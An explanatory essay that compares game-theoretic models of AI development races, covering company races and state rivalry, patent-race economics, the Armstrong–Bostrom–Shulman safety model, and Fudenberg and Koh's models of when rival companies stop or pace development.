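# Models of competition among AI developers: company races compared with state-centred accounts

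## What a race model contains

A race model is a formal description of rivals who each choose how fast and how safely to develop a technology, given what the others choose. Economists have used such models to study patent races since the late 1970s, and researchers began applying them to artificial intelligence in the 2010s. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) sketches this history. The AI versions typically add a shared danger that grows as the rivals hurry.

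Writers on the AI race disagree about whether a developer that speeds up is responding to a commercial competitor or a foreign power. In a company race, the players are AI companies, and no government decides their pace. In a state-centred account, the players are states, above all the United States and China, and companies either carry out national strategy or are not treated as separate actors.

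Both answers are easy to support. In December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" inside the company and delayed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT. Google had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Politicians tend to talk about China. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warns both of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives and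 of leaving AI to authoritarian powers.

People's stated motives are weak evidence of what drives the race. The legal publication Lawfare reported that the leader of a tech trade group called a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws important in the race against China, but a company that dislikes regulation has reason to make that argument whether or not China affects how fast it develops AI. Race models instead start with assumptions about who the players are and what they want, and derive what those players would do.

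### The parts

Every race model has players, choices, a prize, an assumption about information, and an order of moves. Most models of the AI race also include a disaster. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), uses all six parts to model two AI firms.

One paper models the players as profit-maximising firms, but suggests that its results might also apply to competition between the US and China. Treating a company or a country as one player leaves out boards, investors, ministries and elections.

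As of December 2026 the main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, the four that Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, counts as the top companies. Meta belongs on a longer list: it signed a White House safety accord in September along with those four and the chipmaker Nvidia, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In China the developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent. The two leading states are the United States and China, with China about six to seven months behind by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

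The choices are usually about speed. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm pick any speed from zero to one and change it at any time. Simpler models allow two options: racing, which means developing at full speed, and pacing, which means limiting capability growth to what safety work can match. Leaving out an option can settle the answer in advance. A footnote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives an example. A British army memo of 1903 compared three outcomes of railway building near the Persian–Afghan border: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. It concluded that Britain should build, but it left out the outcome in which neither country does.

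The prize is how much more a player gains by coming first than by coming second. Company and state-centred accounts treat it differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls by a smaller amount with its rival's, so two firms that advance equally both earn more. For states, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures security as a state's own capability minus its rival's capability times a "rivalry coefficient". If that coefficient is one, two states that advance equally gain no security.

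A disaster harms all players and becomes more likely when development outpaces safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it permanently ends both firms' profits, regardless of which firm was ahead.

Information covers what each player knows about the other's capabilities and decisions. The order of moves covers whether they choose simultaneously or in turn, and once or repeatedly. These two parts interact. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. A state that one surprise could destroy cannot safely wait.

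### Equilibrium, and two games one number apart

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, a textbook appendix, describes it as each side playing its best response to the other. The table below gives invented payoffs for two players, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher is better.

| | B paces | B races |
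|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each. Both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both paced, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

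Now suppose racing while the other side paces is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a lone leader could not keep its lead for long, and all the other values stay the same. If B paces, A now does best by pacing too, since 3 is more than 2. If B races, A still does best by racing. There are two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race, and both players prefer the first. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who will eat well if they trap a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit.

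The remedies differ because the players' motives differ. Jervis writes that players in a prisoner's dilemma have both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. A races partly to exploit B and partly to avoid being exploited. A promise by B to pace doesn't remove A's incentive to exploit B, so someone has to change the payoffs. With the numbers in the table, a penalty of more than 1 point on whoever races would make pacing the better choice in every case.

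In the stag hunt only the fear remains, so A needs assurance that B will pace. If A thinks B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pacing is the better choice when *p* is above one half. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff from pacing alone. If that payoff is −3 instead of 0, A must be more than 80 percent sure that B will pace. Jervis thought this fear of exploitation was the strongest force behind the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe.

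It also matters who the players are. Companies in one country live under a government that could impose a common rule, meaning a limit on development speed that binds all of them at once. States have nobody above them to do this, which is where Jervis's argument starts. A prisoner's dilemma between OpenAI and Google therefore has an obvious candidate for enforcer, and one between Washington and Beijing does not. (An American rule would still leave Chinese developers unbound, so the neat division between the two cases doesn't hold for long.)

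Whether a real race looks more like a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may depend on how likely disaster is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, makes this point with a small model in which a lone racer either wins or loses control of its AI. Racing alone is tempting only if the chance of disaster is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad disaster is, both measured against nobody building the technology. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and above it the game is a stag hunt. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. Two people who agree on the chance of disaster could therefore be playing different games because they value winning differently.

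### Playing once and playing again

The discussion so far assumes that the players choose only once. In that case, racing is the only rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma, as Jervis says, but it is no longer the only one if the game is repeated indefinitely.

The original game, with the tempting 4 restored, can also be repeated, with an even chance of another round after each one. Each player either always races or follows a conditional plan, pacing until the other side races and then racing for good. If both follow the conditional plan, each expects a total of 6. A player who always races against a conditional pacer expects 5, from 4 in the first round and 1 in any later round, while the pacer expects 1. Two players who always race expect 2 each. These payoffs, ranked 6, 5, 2, 1, make the game a stag hunt. The prospect of later rounds has the same effect as the enforcer, although both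 sides always racing is still an equilibrium.

Political scientists call the prospect of another round the shadow of the future. Oye (1985) adds in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that players must be able to tell cooperation from defection. In the example, if each side notices racing straight away, the conditional plan holds up as long as the chance of another round is at least about 33 percent. If each side notices a round late, the chance must be at least about 58 percent.

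Repetition may not help in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". If he is right, no round follows the decisive one, and the developers are playing the game only once. Whether repetition can help therefore depends partly on how much first place is worth.

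Repetition can also create a dilemma where a single round has none. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners earn 2 each per round, and two careful players earn 1 each. Both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, an ordering game theorists call Deadlock, so a single round poses no dilemma. But risk builds up over the rounds. Across the whole race, two careful players expect 59 each, while two careless ones expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Once the accumulated risk passes roughly 13 percent, carelessness leaves both worse off, even though it still earns more in every round.

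### Hazard rates

Modellers measure risk that builds up over time using a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month, the chance of avoiding disaster for a year is 0.99^12, or about 0.89, so the chance of disaster within the year is about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if no disaster happened in the earlier months. Over five years, the same hazard rate gives about a 45 percent chance of disaster.

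When the hazard varies, the chance of surviving to time *t* is exp(−∫λ(*s*)d*s*), where λ(*s*) is the hazard at each moment *s* and the integral adds it up from the start to *t*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on how far the frontier, the highest capability any developer has reached, is ahead of a steadily advancing safety threshold. A pause therefore doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems go on producing risk until safety work catches up with them. If a pause halved the 1 percent hazard after six months, the chance of disaster over the year would still be between 8 and 9 percent.

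A hazard also changes how players weigh the future. A firm that may not survive until next year values next year's profits less, just as an impatient firm does. A danger that exists whatever anyone does therefore makes restraint harder to sustain, but a danger that comes only from racing is a reason to slow down. A single figure for "the risk from AI" doesn't distinguish between the two.

### What such models can establish

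A race model can show which assumptions produce which behaviour. For example, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* concludes that rival states will reduce safety work to the minimum viable floor. Its security formula contains the two states' capabilities but no term for disaster, so a state in this model has nothing to lose from haste. The conclusion follows from the formula, so someone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the formula, and can point to the missing term for disaster.

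*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which four parameters determine whether both players pause, both race, both want to pause but are afraid to, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints.

Race models are a weak basis for forecasts because their payoffs are invented. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cautions against putting much weight on the specific numbers in its tables beyond their ordering. The ordering is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but thresholds such as the one-in-three chance of another round depend on the exact numbers and would move if the 4 in the table became a 5. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the two games themselves are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that the field needs better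 models of how agreements hold when nobody can enforce them.

Even if the payoffs in a stag hunt were exactly right, they would not determine the outcome, since both pacing and racing are equilibria. Which one the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do, and the payoff table does not include those expectations.

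## The case that rivalry between companies erodes safety

The temptation to race is an assumption in a payoff table, but the economists who studied patent races derived it from how firms compete for a prize that only the first can win.

### Patent races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled several identical firms that each pay a sum up front for research. The more a firm pays, the sooner it can expect a discovery, although the actual date is random. The first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury found that each firm spends more than would be best for all the firms together. Extra spending brings the discovery forward, but it also raises the firm's chance of taking the prize from its rivals, and the firm has no reason to count their loss. Loury also found that too many firms enter, because newcomers keep arriving as long as they can expect a profit.

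In Loury's model, a firm with more rivals spends less, though the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are looking for it. Lee and Wilde's 1980 reformulation, also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, changes one assumption, so that firms pay for research continuously until one succeeds. More rivals then make each firm spend more, because a firm that could soon lose the prize has to hurry, while a firm with no rivals can work at whatever pace is cheapest. AI companies are closer to Lee and Wilde's version because they pay for staff and much of their computing as they go, although a data centre is more like Loury's up-front payment.

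An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the prize is worth $80 billion and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year. A firm that spends $4 billion a year makes the discovery in five years on average, and halving that wait requires four times the annual spending. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm with no rivals would spend $4 billion a year, two firms that planned together would spend about $2.4 billion each, and two rivals would spend about $8.5 billion each.

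This is wasteful but hardly alarming. The rivals lose about a tenth of the value they could have gained from the race, and the public gets the discovery in under two years on average instead of just over three.

In both models a firm's past research has no effect on its present chances, so nobody is ever ahead. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that this isn't really a race. They assumed that firms build up experience, so the one that started earlier is always more likely to make the discovery. They also assumed that the prize is big enough to pay for one research effort but not for two that both run to the end. Under these assumptions, any head start, however small, leaves the leader as the only firm doing the research. The leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival.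 After that, the follower would lose money and have to quit. Both firms can see this in advance, so the follower quits at the start.

The result can fail if the follower can jump ahead. When research has two stages, a lagging firm may make a lucky breakthrough and finish the first stage early. A follower can also catch up before the leader responds if rivals learn of its efforts only after a delay. In these cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a firm that falls far enough behind drops out.

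Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, a thesis that draws on joint work with Christopher Harris, found that how big a lead is enough depends on the distance to the finish, how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficient its research is. In the versions that include luck, firms try hardest when they are close together. In one of these, a tug-of-war that ends when one firm is a set number of stages ahead, effort falls sharply once one firm leads, though neither stops altogether.

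If AI companies behaved like these firms, competition would be less intense when one company had a clear lead than when several were nearly equal. Google's "code red" over ChatGPT and OpenAI's over Gemini 3 look more like a race between near-equals, in which a company that falls behind still expects to regain the lead.

### Adding a disaster

In a patent race, hurrying costs money, and only the firms that chose to race lose it. In models of AI competition, a disaster also harms careful companies and those that stayed out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this may not make companies more cautious, because a loss that all rivals share cancels out of each company's decision.

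Suppose a safe success is worth 10 to the company that achieves it and nothing to the others, while a disaster is worth −20 to every company. Whoever builds AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI has an expected payoff of −8, which is 40 percent of −20. If it joins and has an even chance of coming first, the risk of disaster stays the same, but it gains a 30 percent chance of winning 10. That raises its expected payoff to −5, so it joins, although it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

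The cancellation is exact only if joining does not change the risk. In this example, staying out would be the better choice if one more hurried company pushed the chance of disaster above 52 percent. A model therefore has to account for how much risk the rivals add by competing.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how rivalry could erode safety. It was a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

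Only the winner's safety level, *s*, matters. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skipping precautions. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and the least careful one wins.

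In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that organisations know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. If all *n* teams have chosen the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One team might then consider cutting its safety by a small amount ε.

The cut raises the team's chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the winner's AI works with probability *s*, and then the team gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. The gain from the cut is therefore about ε*se*/μ.

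But if the team was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, the cut makes its AI more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is therefore ε/*n*.

Teams go on cutting safety as long as the gain is larger than the loss. They stop where *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*).

This holds when μ is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams choose complete safety. In the first case, the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1, the chances of disaster are as follows.

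| Teams | Chance of disaster, *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 3/5 |

Safety stops falling before it reaches zero because a lower *s* makes disaster more likely, which reduces the gain from winning.

Adding teams makes the race less safe because each team's chance of winning is 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams. With five teams, a team's carelessness does it no harm four times out of five, because it never gets to build its AI. The gain from moving slightly ahead is the same however many teams there are.

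If two teams have a 50% chance of disaster, halving the enmity between them (*e*) reduces that chance to zero. Doubling μ would do the same, since only the ratio of μ to *e* matters, but Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely fixes μ. Enmity is easier to change, for example by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

For a company, enmity (*e*) is roughly the share of a successful AI's value that the company loses when somebody else builds it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to firms and notes that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster, perhaps because the first mover's advantage is not very strong or because a disaster would damage the wider economy that the firm depends on. A windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, would reduce *e*. It might have to reduce *e* a lot, since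 with four companies and μ = 1, the risk disappears only when *e* is 0.25 or less.

As in other race models, the exact numbers are only illustrative, and even the direction of each effect depends on the set-up. In this model, somebody always builds the AI, no team can wait, and each team chooses only once. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they go straight to the equilibrium and leave out how teams might respond to one another.

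### Customers, courts and learning

In the score *c* − *s*, every precaution counts as lost speed, which may not be right for a company with customers. A bank won't buy a system that leaks its clients' accounts, so a developer may win business by being careful.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that harm a product's buyers from those that harm outsiders. Market forces encourage companies to prevent the first kind, because buyers who get hurt go elsewhere, but do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm third parties. The objection that markets reward safety therefore holds for reliability and other kinds of safety customers notice. A company could do well on those and still neglect the risk of a disaster that would mostly harm people who never bought anything from it.

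Liability law is supposed to deal with harm to outsiders by making companies pay for it. But a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the developer can expect to lose only $5 billion, because in the worst case it loses the $500 billion and no more. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on removing the risk, although for society that would be a bargain. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. (If the disaster is bad enough, there is no court left to hear the case.)

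Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurance could help. Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual would have a reason to inspect all of the developers, but Trout doesn't expect one to form without a legal mandate.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) conclude that companies may still race even under a liability rule that makes them bear the right amount of harm. Their model includes some of the learning that Armstrong and colleagues left out. Two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. A release shows everyone whether the system is safe, while private tests give only imperfect signals. The company that releases first gets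 a larger share of the market. The two systems may have similar flaws because developers build them in similar ways.

On this account, the chance to learn from each other's releases can make two companies either too cautious or too hasty. Each would like the other to go first and show whether the technology is safe, so sometimes fewer release early than would be best for the two together. At other times both release too early because neither wants to give up the first mover's share. Which happens depends partly on the risk. When the danger is real but moderate, rivalry leads the companies to release too early. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, they hold back too much, and at still higher risks neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

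Rival companies are more likely to release their systems prematurely if those systems tend to have similar flaws. A lead is worth most when both companies' systems turn out to be safe, since a rival with an unsafe system won't be competing for the market. Similar systems are more likely to be safe together, which raises the expected value of a lead.

Choi and colleagues find that well-designed liability can bring the companies' joint interest into line with society's, but each company still gains by moving before the other. Removing that incentive means shrinking the first mover's advantage or making the systems less alike, and governments have few ways to do either. The three economists therefore suggest that direct regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act, may be justified.

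They assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system after the first period and prevent any further harm. This makes their model more optimistic about learning from failure than a model of the worst disasters could be, because nobody can apply the lessons of an irreversible first failure.

### Does another competitor make things worse?

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams raises the risk, at least when nobody knows any team's capabilities. When teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters enough. By contrast, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that risk is highest with two competitors and that each additional one makes the rest more careful.

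In Polborn's model, each of *N* companies decides how loosely to restrain its AI. Looser restraints make a stronger product, but if any company loosens them past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a disaster. Every company loses 1 in a disaster. Otherwise, the company that wins the competition gets π and the others get 0. α measures how decisive a small advantage is.

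All the companies end up equally loose. A company that is more careful than its most careless rival gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens too. The company that most wants to win therefore sets the level for everyone. If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of disaster in the best equilibrium is

1 / [1 + *N*²(1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1)απ)].

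In one of Polborn's cases, π = 0.1 and α = 30. A disaster is then ten times as bad as winning is good, but a company that is 10 percent looser than its single rival wins about 95 percent of the time. The formula gives a 42 percent chance of disaster with two companies, 35 percent with four and 21 percent with ten. If α is only 3, a small advantage matters much less, and the chance with two companies is just under 7 percent. These are the best outcomes available, and total recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium as well.

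The two models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety because they differ on whose carelessness can cause harm. In Armstrong's model, a team that loses the race never builds its AI, so its carelessness is harmless. With more teams, each is more likely to lose and so has less to fear from its own shortcuts. In Polborn's model, every company has a product in use, and any of those products can cause the disaster. A company that goes too far suffers as much with nine rivals as with one, but it gains less by going further because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

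Polborn's assumption fits AI companies in 2026 better than Armstrong's, because they all have products in use at the same time. Armstrong's assumption would fit a future in which the first AGI ends the competition.

Polborn's result also holds only if the newcomer values winning no more than the existing companies do. If a third company joins the first two and values winning at 0.2 instead of 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 42 to about 56 percent. Real entrants may well value winning more, since a company that badly wants to win has more reason to enter.

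### Speed and safety from one budget

A year later, Polborn and two other economists built a model in which more competitors do raise the risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that companies must divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting them into safety lowers the chance of disaster but delays AGI.

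In Polborn's earlier model, restraint required no direct sacrifice, but here companies must divide their engineers and chips between safety and speed. If the industry's total resources stay fixed and more companies share them, each company puts a larger share of its portion into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. As in patent races, companies favour speed because spending on it, unlike spending on safety, takes some of the chance of winning away from rivals.

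The model also has a critical market size. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a company when there are fewer competitors than this, but the value turns negative when there are more, and the companies race anyway. In the earlier example, where a safe success is worth 10 and a disaster is worth −20, AGI is worth having only if the chance of disaster is below one third. Each new competitor raises that chance, and with enough companies it passes one third. In a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that companies carry on because of the same cancellation as before, since a company suffers from a disaster whether or not it took part and so may as well try to win.

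Competitive pressure could explain why people who run AI companies warn about AI while building it. In September 2026, around the time OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company may support regulation for selfish reasons, because if its rivals must follow the same rule, it no longer faces pressure to cut safety. But a company that wanted rules its smaller competitors can't afford would also behave this way, so the behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

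Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of disaster depends on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few companies, because each can put resources into safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market and increase it in a concentrated one. A regulator would have to know which case applied, and that depends on how much companies fear a disaster, which is hard to observe.

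Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. Adding a competitor would normally make things worse, but in some circumstances a cautious one improves the outcome by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private companies to take more care. A public project that came under pressure to win would just be another well-funded competitor in the race.

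The model supports consolidation more directly, since fewer companies means less pressure to hurry. Armstrong and colleagues likewise thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most helpful way to reduce their number. But a merged developer would hold a great deal of power. Whoever controls the only AGI could set terms for customers, workers and perhaps governments, and competition law is one of the few existing tools for preventing that. Armstrong's model has no term for this danger, and the winner's prize is the same whether it beat its rivals or merged with them.

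A single company would not necessarily be careful enough either. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist's release timing matches society's interest only when the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to its own profit. If a company would pay for a tenth of the damage from a disaster, the first ratio is 9, so it will be too willing to release early unless its customers gain nine times as much as it does. A merger removes the pressure from rivals, but the company is still judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it might cause.

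A company can also reduce the pressure without merging, by committing to go slower. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the commitment is convincing, its competitors slow down too, and all the companies can end up better off. But it is hard to make the commitment convincing, because rivals know that a company that announces a slower pace but keeps its chips and engineers can speed up again whenever it likes.

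## The case that rival companies can restrain each other

If one company slows down, its rivals may notice and slow down too. The models in which competition erodes safety mostly leave this out. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company chooses only once, so a company considering whether to hold back has to take its rivals' plans as fixed.

In the earlier example, where AGI had a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, a company got −8 by staying out and −5 by joining, because its rival was going to build AGI either way. If the rival would stop when it saw the company stop, staying out would be worth 0, and the company would have no reason to join.

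Grace (2026) argues informally in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". Developers do hurry and call it a race, but this only shows that they think speed benefits them, and they could be wrong.

Fudenberg and Koh have built two models of companies that care only about profit and would lose all of it in a disaster. In both models, the companies sometimes stop or slow down without any outside rule. The basic versions assume that each company immediately sees what the other does. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies are slow to learn what the others are doing, distrust each other or cannot see each other's capabilities.

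### Stopping for good

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from a remark by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so." They model when two companies with that preference would stop.

Both companies advance at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a company that stops can't start again. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard rate, which is the rate at which a disaster ends all profits for good, depends on the frontier and never falls as the frontier advances. In this model the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both companies have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. The disaster is like a hidden line somewhere ahead,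 which the companies avoid if they stop before reaching it.

Take a company whose rival has already stopped. If it develops for another month, its profit in every later month will be higher by some percentage. It also runs that month's risk of losing all its later profits. The gain and the loss are both shares of the same future profits, so the company only has to compare two rates. If another month would raise profits by 5 percent and the hazard is 3 percent a month, it carries on. In symbols, it carries on while

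∂ log π(*a*, *b*)/∂*a* > λ(*a*),

where π is its profit, *a* is its own technology, *b* is its rival's technology and λ(*a*) is the hazard. How impatient the company is makes no difference, because impatience shrinks the gain and the loss equally.

A company that follows this rule accepts a lot of danger. The company in the example would carry on despite a hazard of 3 percent a month, which adds up to about a 31 percent chance of disaster in a year.

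### How far the frontier goes

With both companies still active, each has to consider how the other will respond. Fudenberg and Koh find an upper limit on the frontier that holds in every equilibrium. It is the point at which two equally capable companies would stop if each assumed the other would stay at its present capability. That assumption makes each company too optimistic about the gain from advancing, because its rival is still moving and will take back some of it, so a company that anticipates this would go no further.

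The proof works backwards from that point. Suppose one company gets there after its rival has stopped. The hazard is now at least as large as the proportional gain, so it stops as well. (This step assumes that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain from a company's own progress, so a rival that stopped further back gives the survivor no extra reason to continue.)

Suppose both companies are still active at the limit. If either one stops, the other becomes a lone survivor and, as just shown, stops immediately. A company can therefore ensure, by stopping, that the two end up level and out of danger. It can't do better by carrying on, because the extra profit would not outweigh the risk even if its rival had stopped, and if its rival kept going, the company would earn less and face the danger for longer. So neither company goes past the limit.

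Past the limit, the companies are in a stag hunt, except that either can stop first and know that the other will follow. This requires no promise or penalty. The argument also works for more than two companies, because each one that stops leaves the rest in the same position with one fewer competitor.

The frontier also has a lower limit, which is the point where a monopolist (a company whose rival has made no progress) would stop. The last company to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a monopolist, because its rival has made some progress. The two companies can't agree to stop together earlier, since each would then want to be the one that carries on. For the same reason, they either stop at different times, with the frontier ending short of the upper limit, or stop together at the upper limit.

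How much danger this allows depends on how customers respond to a lead. In one of the paper's examples, a company's profit grows as its technology improves, and a lead also wins it a larger share of the market. With one set of illustrative numbers, profits grow at a rate of 0.3 when two level companies advance together. If only one advances, its profits grow at a rate of 0.8, with the extra 0.5 coming at its rival's expense. The hazard starts at 0.2 and rises exponentially at a rate of 0.4. These numbers give the following stopping points.

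| Stopping point | Hazard when they stop | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the two companies together | 0.30 | 22% |
| Lower limit | 0.43 | 44% |
| Upper limit | 0.80 | 78% |

For these numbers, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both companies stop at the upper limit. The companies do restrain each other, but a disaster has probably happened by then. Even at the lower limit, they have gone well past the point that would suit them both.

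In another example, the companies sell the same product and better technology cuts their costs. The limits are much closer together here, and with a constant hazard of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 23 percent at the lower limit and 25 percent at the upper one. Rivalry still does harm, because part of what each company gains from lower costs comes from taking the other's sales. With these numbers, the two companies would never have started if they could have agreed on a stopping point.

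### If the danger outlasts the stop

Stopping helps in this model because it ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the hazard persists after both companies stop, because the systems they have already built stay dangerous. A company then bears the present hazard whatever it does, so carrying on harms it only by increasing that hazard further. It stops when the proportional gain falls below λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and *r* is the discount rate.

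Under this rule, a high but constant hazard would not stop any company, because its λ′ is zero. Raising the hazard by the same amount everywhere would prolong the race, because companies that already face severe danger have little future profit left to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. In the market-share example, λ′/(*r* + λ) never exceeds 0.4, while a company level with its rival gains at 0.8, so the race has no upper limit.

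The limit also fails if a company can stop and later start again. The proof holds only if stopping is final, so that the company still racing knows its rival will stay where it is. The threat of resuming could keep a race going beyond the old limit, but it could also support an earlier and better stopping point, since each company would know that if it resumed, its rival would too.

### Keeping pace with safety

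Real AI companies can slow down and speed up again, and their existing systems may remain dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh include both features in their model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which appeared in September 2026 as company heads were calling for pacing.

Each company's speed ranges from 0 to 1, and its capability *A* is the total of its past speeds. The safety threshold advances at a fixed rate *g*, also between 0 and 1, and there is a hazard only while the frontier is above it. Company *i*'s profit, when its rival is company *j*, is

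exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ).

A company's own progress at full speed raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit at the smaller rate β.

The racing strategy is to develop at full speed in every situation. The pacing strategy depends on where a company stands. A company that is behind races until it catches up. Two companies that are level race while they are below the threshold and move at speed *g* once they reach it. They pause if they are a little above it, but race if they are far above it, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety work to catch up. A leader does whatever benefits it most against a follower that is racing to catch up. It may wait for the follower immediately, continue for a while and then wait, or never slow down.

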